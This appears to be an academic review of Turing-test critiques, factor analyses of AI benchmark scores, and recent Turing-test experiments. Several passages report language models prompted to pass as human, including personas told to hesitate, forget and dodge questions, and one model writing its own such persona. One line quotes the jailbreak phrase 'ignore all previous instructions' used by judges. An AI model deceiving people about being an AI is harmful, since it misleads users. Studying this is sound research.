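The classic argument that the Turing test is too easy uses a lookup-table machine. Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. The machine stores every sensible conversation up to some length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and types its next line. After the judge's second remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and picks again.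 It can answer anything as an intelligent person would, but the only intelligence involved is that of the people who compiled the list. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every situation, actual or possible, even though only one is intelligent.

Shieber replied that no such table could physically exist. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example gives no reason to examine how a machine works inside. Language models are not lookup tables. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 in which the model's sequences of up to four words often appeared in its training text, while longer ones were mostly new. A model could still reuse familiar patterns of solution in new words, so a weaker form of Block's worry remains a reason to test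 systems on unfamiliar problems.

Robert French argued in 1990 that only something very like a human could pass the Turing test. His "subcognitive" questions rely on associations that people form without noticing. A judge might ask how good a name "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear, and then for a glamorous film star. People tend to agree on the answers without being able to say why. French thought a machine, however intelligent, would need to have experienced the world as people do to answer like them.

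*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, by Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), extends Turing's game to any two agents. A passes against B if B can do little better than guess which is another copy of B and which is A imitating B. In one proof, B asks for a password that every copy of B knows. A fails, whatever else it can do, but passes perfectly if it may question a copy of B beforehand and get the password. Much of what makes an answer sound human is like that password, in that a system can pick it up from earlier human answers.

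Text-trained models have had an unusual opportunity to learn human associations, because people have written them into billions of sentences. Lupyan and colleagues think that such models learn "the world through human eyes", including relationships between perceptions. If so, French's questions may no longer be especially hard for them. The questions would still be hard for an equally capable machine that had learned by handling objects, so the test would favour the text-trained model. Putting the same questions to both machines would be an easy way to check this conjecture.

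Mitropolsky and colleagues also ran their game among nine language models and got a ranking consistent with standard benchmarks. That suggests the game measures more than style, although the agreement is weaker evidence where those benchmarks also consist of written questions. Mitropolsky and colleagues group Block, French, and Hayes and Ford as critics who say that success reflects human cultural or stylistic habits. The description fits French well, but Block's objection was about the processing behind the answers.

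Hayes and Ford, who criticised the design of Turing's game in 1995, also rejected its goal. They wanted AI researchers to build machines that extend human abilities instead of imitating people. A machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly has to hide this ability to pass, so a real strength counts against it. Turing could answer that he never took failure as proof of anything. That would defend his argument, but not the use of the win rate as a measure.

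In 1991, Stevan Harnad proposed a harder test, the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with objects and people as well as in what it can say. Harnad thought words must connect to things to have meaning, and compared learning from words alone to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In his test, the machine would have to see the glass on the edge of the table for itself. The test is also very expensive, and a paralysed person would fail it. Lupyan and colleagues offer a partial reply to the dictionary argument, since text-trained models have learned perceptual and causal relationships that many researchers thought could not be learned from text.

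In 2016 Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso introduced a collection of proposals to replace the Turing test with several challenges. One was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the examinee has to say what is too big. Another was to have a robot assemble furniture. Within a few years, language models were getting about nine in ten of the original Winograd sentences right. It is hard to know how much understanding that took, but each sentence already described the objects and the problem in words, while a robot assembling furniture would have to find the parts itself.

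### Missing senses and new inputs

Blind, deaf and paralysed people are generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require every sense and every kind of movement. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out motor skills and touch for a similar reason, because it is meant to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. But it includes sight and hearing, so a blind adult would lose the 10 points for visual processing and some of the points for working memory, and could never reach the 100 per cent that stands for AGI. General intelligence therefore doesn't require matching the whole profile of a well-educated adult. A defender of typed tests may then ask why a machine's lack of sight should count against it.

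A sense is a way of getting information, and a capacity is what somebody can do with it. Blind people lack one source of spatial information but still have spatial reasoning, since they learn the layout of a house, judge shapes by touch and remember where they left things. Deaf people who sign use the same language areas of the brain as people who speak. The children in the studies that Lupyan and colleagues cite had difficulties because they were deprived of language, which deafness need not involve. A typed test leaves out sight and hearing, which may be fair, but it also leaves much of spatial reasoning untested, and the examiner cannot assume that a machine has it.

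Examiners routinely solve this problem for people by changing the medium of the test. Kean and colleagues could not give verbal syllogisms to patients with aphasia, so they used patterns of shapes. If they had insisted on words, they would have recorded two people with excellent reasoning ability as incapable of logic. The equivalent for a machine that writes well is to test what it can do without words.

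Testing models with more than text has become easier, because current models accept images and sound, and some can carry out actions on a computer or through a robot. An examiner can now show a model a glass on a table instead of describing it, so test developers no longer need to restrict every question to words. The phrase "trained on text" only partly describes such systems, and their lack of senses is a weaker argument against them than it was in 2023, when GPT-4 scored zero for both sight and hearing in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. However, a model may have trained on pictures very similar to those in a test. Until someone shows that object recognition and memory go together in machines, a high score for recognising objects predicts a model's memory no better than a high score for vocabulary does.

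## Whether AI test scores reduce to one number

If machines fit the scalar view, a model that beats another on one benchmark should usually beat it on the others too. Correlating benchmark scores across many AI models, as Krakauer does, can test this. Several groups have done this calculation, and most find one large factor, but they disagree about whether it is shrinking and what produces it.

### A general factor in 591 models

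For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site listed 3,862 models, but many were near-copies of one another, which can inflate correlations, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591.

The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, whereas the average in human samples is usually 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

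However, neither a single factor nor the CHC pattern of g above several broad abilities fit the scores well. The structure that did fit had a general factor for all twelve tests, a weaker factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. One number therefore captured most, but not all, of the differences between models.

Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the correlations are higher than in people. Random error weakens correlations, and benchmarks have little of it because many contain hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so narrowness probably doesn't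 explain the whole difference.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they doubt that it measures intelligence. Models make mistakes that people of low ability avoid. A model may also have practised a benchmark's type of problem in training, and Gignac would then call its success achievement. A general factor of achievement would look the same in the data as one of intelligence. Pupils at a good school, for example, may do better in every subject. Ilić and Gignac left open which of the two their factor reflects, although Krakauer writes that they concluded in favour of achievement.

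### Krakauer's comparison over time

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed as companies build different kinds of models. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He reports that 42 per cent of the possible scores are available, but his own count of 246 out of 546 gives 45 per cent. Only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). For these 19 models, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in scores on the five benchmarks.

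Part of that figure reflects progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores would correlate even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component then accounts for 77 per cent, and all ten correlations are still positive, averaging 0.71. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at programming.

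Krakauer compares his 77 per cent with the 66 per cent that Ilić and Gignac found, but they used a different kind of factor analysis. For their twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73, the variance formula gives a first component that accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variance, so the two studies agree more closely than they appear to.

He then repeated the analysis within four periods, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. For two periods he also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, to see how large the first component would be by chance if the tests were unrelated.

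| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Chance result exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79 per cent | not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92 per cent | 61 per cent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80 per cent | 64 per cent |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64 per cent | not calculated |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked while every company was scaling up the same approach, then weakened as companies began to specialise in reasoning, code and tool use. The last row can't support this, because it has only four models. Even with seven models, unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty, and with four they would do so more often. Krakauer says he cannot test this period statistically.

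He treats the second component in the last period as a possible new dimension because he calculates its variance as 1.88. That figure is too high. The variances of all the components of four standardised tests must add up to 4, so if the first accounts for 64 per cent, only 1.44 remains for the rest. He probably divided by the number of models when standardising the scores but by one fewer when calculating the correlations. With four models, this would inflate every variance by a third, and the corrected value is 1.41.

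The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is better supported but still uncertain. A correlation of 0.73 among seven independent models has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, and averaging six correlations from the same models helps only a little. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the fall, because each period is short. But the earlier period lasts thirteen months and the later one six, and he estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year. The average score on the five-benchmark battery also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and tests separate models less well when many scores are near the top. The shorter period and the higher scores could both have lowered the correlations without any specialisation.

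His other sign of change is that the weights in the first component shifted by an angle of 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. This is a small shift: the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample moves the weights by almost as much, so the shift mainly reflects that one model.

### What remains after removing the first component

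Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlating what is left. These correlations average −0.24, and seven of the ten are negative. He infers that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which more of one ability means less of another.

However, an average close to −0.24 is what the calculation must produce. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. A model with scores of 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 has an average of 1.0 and is left with 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. These remainders add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance. If each test's remainders have a variance of v, and the average covariance between two tests is c, then

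5v + 20c = 0

c/v = −1/4

With K tests, the average leftover correlation is −1/(K − 1). Random noise would give the same average, so it is not evidence of specialisation. Among 19 models, noise would also make about eight or nine of the ten correlations negative. In the four-benchmark battery, four of the six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next, but this is unsurprising because all four were negative and the expected correlation with four tests is −1/3.

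The pattern between groups of tests is more informative. The leftover correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The strong negative correlation also appears in each of the two middle periods separately. Noise would rarely produce values this far from −0.25, although such extremes are more likely here because models from the same company are not independent. Krakauer interprets MATH and GPQA Diamond as tests of reasoning, and GSM8K and HumanEval as tests of routine execution.

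His statistical test never retains a second component, but for the 19 models it could not have. The first component accounts for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, which leaves at most 0.5 for the second. The test would retain the second only if its variance exceeded 1.48.

A simpler explanation is that the two groups differ in difficulty. Suppose a weak, a medium and a strong model score 20, 90 and 95 on an easy test, and 10, 20 and 80 on a hard one. The ranking is the same on both, but the medium model scores close to the strong one on the easy test and close to the weak one on the hard test. After its average is subtracted from its scores, it therefore looks like a specialist in easy questions. All easy tests would share this pattern, so the remaining scores on them would correlate positively with each other and negatively with those on hard tests. School arithmetic and short programs are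 easier than competition mathematics and postgraduate science, so one underlying ability could produce much of Krakauer's pattern. To rule this out, he would need a method that allows for the curved relationship between ability and scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, does allow for that curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

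score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. In the original fit, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the first GPT-4 had 1.60. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score about 88 per cent and GPT-4 about 23 per cent.

A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have been tested on benchmarks from both sets. This is useful because benchmarks quickly become too easy, and few developers test new models on old ones.

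The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It fits all the data together, so a model's index can change slightly when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores stay the same. The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly added benchmarks feed into the index.

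The index cannot show that capability is one number, because its formula assumes that it is. The program would still produce one C per model if it were given scores on two unrelated kinds of test. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The match between predicted and actual scores provides some evidence on the question. The predictions account for 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

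Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this reversal, because the formula already includes difficulty. The pattern is better evidence of specialisation than Krakauer's negative average, though Ho and colleagues call the evidence weak.

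Two models with the same index can have different strengths, and Epoch AI warns that a very specialised model may score low overall despite excelling in its own field. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In one of its examples, a model scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

The general index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers would change. Because the index gives each benchmark a single difficulty, it can't represent a task that is easy for one kind of mind and hard for another.

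A ten-point gap also doesn't necessarily mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals in both. Epoch AI says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that equivalence depends on the assumed curve. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how much more intelligent one is than another.

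### One dimension, two or many

Epoch AI also looked for dimensions that its index leaves out. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the same collection, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component weighted every benchmark positively and accounted for about half the variance. A second, borderline component gave high scores to models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Its five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness". This profile describes models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may differ.

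The analysis needed a complete table, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This can strengthen whatever pattern already dominates the data. Even so, the first component was much smaller than Krakauer's, perhaps because the battery included images, video and computer use. But the models and method also differed, so the comparison can't prove that the wider battery was the cause.

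Most other studies also find one dominant dimension:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a single general factor in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.
- *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) gives the first component 75 per cent of the variance across eight kinds of task in Danish.
- *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives 80 per cent for 950 measures taken on 14 models, compared with 9 per cent in shuffled data. The rest was too large to be measurement error, but it was spread over many small components and did not form a second dimension.

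Other analyses describe several dimensions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components captured about 97 per cent of the variance among 77 openly available models, though one component could account for most of this. They could link the components to topics such as reasoning and coding. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks, needed five components to reach 97 per cent, and could not clearly link them to such topics.

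A 2023 study led by Ryan Burnell found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation in that study as 0.56. Three positively correlated factors could still have a general factor above them, as in CHC theory. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between these studies to their choice of tests and models. Psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries that cover most human abilities, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

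The battery also limits what any factor analysis can detect. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that the number of significant components is only a lower limit on the number of capacities. An ability stays hidden if no benchmark measures it or if the models hardly differ in it. If every model were equally unable to form new memories, a memory test would reveal the weakness in the raw scores but add nothing to the correlations. A strong general factor therefore shows only that models that score higher on one test in the battery tend to score higher on the others, not that models are good at everything.

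Even with a strong general factor, many rankings depend on how much weight each test gets. In the earlier example of ten tests that all correlated at 0.5, one of two randomly chosen people won every test in 18 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.7, close to what Ilić and Gignac and Krakauer found, the same calculation gives about 35 per cent. In the other two-thirds of pairs, each person wins at least one test, so the ranking depends on the weights. The leading AI models are closer together than a random pair, so their ranking is likely to depend on the weights even more often. A single number therefore works well for comparing an old, small model with a new, large one, but less well for choosing between this year's best models.

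### Why the scores might correlate

The explanation most favourable to the scalar view is that all the tests use one general process, such as working out which parts of a problem matter, so that improving it would raise every score. Epoch AI calls a world like this "deep". Some history supports the idea, since large models quickly overtook specialised programs on many language tasks once developers began training them to predict the next word in web text.

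Like Thomson's random elements, shared data and scale could produce the same correlations without such a process. Most developers train on overlapping text from the web, and those with more money can improve many abilities at once. Suppose three companies spend 10, 20 and 30 million dollars on each of five unrelated skills, and every extra million buys the same improvement. The scores would correlate perfectly, even though training in one skill never helped another. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world and takes Claudiness as slight evidence for it, since Anthropic's investment in programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

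Model size explains only part of the factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If size affected test scores only through general ability, holding size constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of scale, which also includes the amount of training data and computing power. Controlling for all three might lower the correlation much further.

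A third possibility is that the tests are too similar. If most of them consist of written questions, an ability to handle text will affect every score and look like general intelligence. Epoch AI classified benchmarks as mathematics, coding, reasoning or other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within these categories and 0.68 between them. The small gap suggests that a test's subject matters little. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of written questions, because mathematics and coding tests are both usually written.

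Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game, each in text and in images. The models did worse with images on all three. In the token search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information was also given in words. A high text score can therefore overstate how well a model handles pictures. Text and image scores could still be correlated, since the best models in text could also be the best with images. Overall scores on the three tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks.

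### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

More benchmark scores would make the existing estimates more precise. About a hundred independent models would be enough to measure a correlation of 0.7 to within roughly 0.1. But companies choose a model's size, data and training together, so even a very large sample might not separate the effects of these three factors.

An experiment could separate them. Researchers would start with several copies of one model and give each copy the same amount of extra training, but in a different skill, such as arithmetic, programming or recognising objects. Every copy would then take the whole battery, with new questions in text, images and actions. A further group of models would share the same data and computing budget but differ in design. The explanations predict different results:

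| Change | Shared mechanism | Shared data and scale | Mostly text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training in one skill | Other skills improve too | Mainly that skill improves | Other written tests improve |
| Same data and budget, different designs | Scores still correlate | Correlations largely disappear | Written tests still correlate |
| More tests in images and actions | General factor stays strong | General factor stays strong if spending covers these skills | General factor weakens |

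The extra training would also need a control for familiarity. A model that practises written arithmetic may do better on a science test only because it has learned to give answers in the expected form. To reduce this problem, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives each model a short round of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to familiarise it with the task before testing. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed more closely afterwards, so unequal practice had made mathematical ability look more divided than it was. Because both benchmarks test mathematics, the result doesn't show whether mathematics and vision share anything.

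Small models would make the full experiment affordable, but a shared mechanism might appear only in large ones. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether training in one skill helps the others more as models grow.

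## What Turing-test experiments have measured

A benchmark score depends on a machine's answers and a marking scheme, while a Turing-test score also depends on what the judge asks, what the judge expects of machines, and how the competing human behaves. Jones and Bergen first reported their results in 2025. Their fuller version in PNAS, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

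### Win rates with and without a persona

The 284 participants in the five-minute experiments were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers recruited through Prolific. Each person played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Games | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
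|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 247 | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 123 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every language model received a prompt, or written instructions, stating that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The prompt also described the game and gave recent news. The persona version added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best among five prompts in a pilot study, so the results show what the models can do with a well-chosen prompt.

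Instructing GPT-4.5 to use slang doubled its win rate but can't have given it new facts or improved its reasoning, so the extra 37 percentage points must come mainly from manner. Following such an instruction convincingly for five minutes does take ability, which a simple script like ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, lacks. A high win rate is therefore evidence of that ability, but a low one is much weaker evidence of inability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is vastly more capable at almost any other written task. In an earlier two-party test with a persona, judges called GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time.

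Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a language model without any would admit to being one. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good reasons to accept that the systems passed, but they don't establish what passing measures. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so for themselves.

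### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and explored opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. (One game can fall into several of these categories.)

Conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, about four of them from the judge. A machine that could handle 90 per cent of all topics would handle all four questions about two times in three if their topics were chosen at random, and the judges' questions were far from random. Dennett's argument for the test assumed a judge who looks for weaknesses anywhere, but few of these judges did.

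The judges' reasons also had little to do with intelligence. The most common was linguistic style, such as a typo, in 27 per cent of games, followed by the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Some judges could only say that a witness felt right. Judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something, so knowing too much could reveal a machine. ELIZA sometimes passed as human because it was rude or seemed sarcastic, which judges did not expect of an AI.

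The most accurate judges said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model stop imitating a human. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other approach. They may have benefited from shared knowledge, such as where students eat lunch. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy.

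Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may measure humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They argue against the idea that simple tricks explain the passes, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But that comparison raises the standard only for whatever the judge pays attention to, which could be just typos and slang.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, a result Chen and colleagues use in their case that AGI has arrived. The figure is odd for a test of indistinguishability, because it would have been close to 50 if judges couldn't tell the machine from the person. A judge who knew about the pattern could have picked whichever witness seemed *less* human and been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can be better than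 most of them at meeting a judge's expectations. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Testing this would be inexpensive and would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from the role.

### Longer games and an opposite result

Jones and Bergen cite two other three-party tests, with older language models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. In one of these, Temtsin and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit. Their machine, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled only one participant.

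The lack of a time limit might explain this result, and Jones and Bergen's second version allows a partial check. They ran 396 new games with 205 Prolific workers and made every game last fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Conversations now had a median of 22 messages, and GPT-5 and LLaMa still did at least as well as the people.

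Longer games may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA from 27 to 17. Neither fall is statistically reliable on its own. The 95 per cent interval for LLaMa's runs from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 2. GPT-5's result can't be compared with GPT-4.5's in this way, because both the model and the duration changed.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also ran a test without a time limit, but their result differed from Temtsin and colleagues'. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and judges did no better than chance against GPT-5.2. But a game's length is a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge questioned anyone. These judges asked about five questions each, roughly as many as in the five-minute games, partly because everyone was also answering someone else's questions.

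So time alone probably doesn't explain why GPT-4-Turbo failed. It was an older model, and the American experiments show that changing the prompt can take the same model from clear failure to clear success. Because the studies differ in model, prompt, judges and duration, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The results are also compatible, since GPT-4-Turbo failed with one prompt and GPT-4.5 passed with another. Neither result shows that language models in general pass or fail.

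### The Finnish experiment and the problem of proving equality

Segersven and Henttonen expected the machine to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from formal written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 people completed the game in Finnish. After each question, a judge saw one answer from a person and one from GPT-5.2. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three questions.

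The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt, to reduce their own influence on the result. It produced a persona aged 18 to 35 whose aim was to be believable, "not to appear intelligent or helpful". The persona should hesitate, forget details and sometimes dodge questions. This qualifies Bergen's remark, because a newer model could evidently work out what seems human when asked to do so as a separate task. The researchers gave it one advantage by telling it to match the length of the human's answer.

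They scored the final verdicts with an identification ratio. Verdicts that a judge marked as uncertain count as undecided, and

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / all verdicts

The judges gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and three undecided. The ratio, which is correct minus incorrect verdicts divided by all verdicts, was therefore 1/36, or about 0.03. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means every verdict was correct. Because 0.03 did not differ significantly from 0, the model met the researchers' preregistered criterion for passing.

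How much does that establish? The verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of the average is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16. For a sample of 36, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.03 standard errors either way:

0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16, or about −0.30 to 0.36

If judges decide every case, the ratio is twice the share of correct verdicts minus 1, and the interval corresponds to judges being right between 35 and 68 per cent of the time. In the American study, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36 per cent of its games. Judges were therefore right in 64 per cent, and the ratio would have been about 0.28, which is within the interval. So the Finnish data are compatible with a machine as easy to detect as one that clearly failed among the American undergraduates.

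Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists, and a criterion that only requires such a failure is easier to meet in a smaller experiment. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of 76 games, which was not significantly below half, but the same rate over 300 games would have been significantly below it. To show equality, researchers should state beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, then collect enough games for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that margin. For a margin of 0.1 on either side of zero, the Finnish experiment would have needed around 360 games, ten times as many as it had.

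Jones and Bergen partly avoid this problem. Their judges spotted ELIZA reliably, which shows that they weren't all guessing, and they took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human well over 50 per cent of the time, so its pass doesn't depend on a failure to detect a difference. The Finnish study had no comparably weak program, but it recorded a judgement after every question, and these judgements show that its judges weren't guessing either. When they relied on language, the ratio was −0.35, so they were wrong much more often than right.

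Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They took it as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, but the judge chose the other witness because it had left out a comma and used a spoken word form. Judges did better when they asked about memories and tastes (0.14) or about things language models are known to be good or bad at (0.29).

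In sociologists' games where people imitate members of another community, language has consistently been the most accurate clue. It failed in this experiment because judges underestimated what a model could write. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, with a result that also depends on how much the judges know about AI. For example, the same GPT-5.2 model could start to fail if Finns learn to distrust slang.

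### Groups, particular people and other machines

Three other studies from 2026 change who takes part or whom the machine has to imitate.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, mixed 17 people with 19 AI agents in chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone, including the machines, had to say which of the others were human. People's accuracy was 72 per cent and the machines' was 47 per cent. The researchers describe accuracy in two different ways. In one, an answer counted as correct only if it identified every human and nobody else, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. In the other, accuracy refers to labelling individual participants. By that second definition, people would have been about as accurate if they had called everybody a machine, because half of the participants they labelled human were machines, so each right "human"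 label was offset by a wrong one.

The agents used four open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. People wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many and made half as many spelling mistakes. People were best at spotting agents built on the largest model. This could be chance, since there were only four models, but it doesn't support the idea that a more capable model is automatically harder to detect.

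A machine can also try to pass as somebody the judge knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first had groups of three acquaintances play without a machine. One person imitated another while both discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules barred off-topic personal questions. Judges identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, which doesn't differ reliably from guessing.

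The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, using a language model, his autobiography, a personality test and an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues acted as judges. In 7 rounds out of 10 they chose the system over a friend imitating him, and in 13 out of 20 they chose him over the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the confidence interval for the second runs from 43 to 82 per cent. The rounds with a human imitator matter more for interpreting the test, because if acquaintances can barely tell an imitator from the real person, a machine's success at the same task needn't reflect any unusual ability. Failure wouldn't show a lack of intelligence either, since many intelligent people are poor mimics.

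In the version for arbitrary agents, the judge is usually a machine too. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that their nine language models asked one another about style, but also asked scientific and logical questions more often than human judges do. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, with another copy of Claude as the judge. The judge asked Gemini whether it was acting more like Claude than usual. Gemini admitted that it was, and the judge took this self-criticism as evidence that it was the real Claude.

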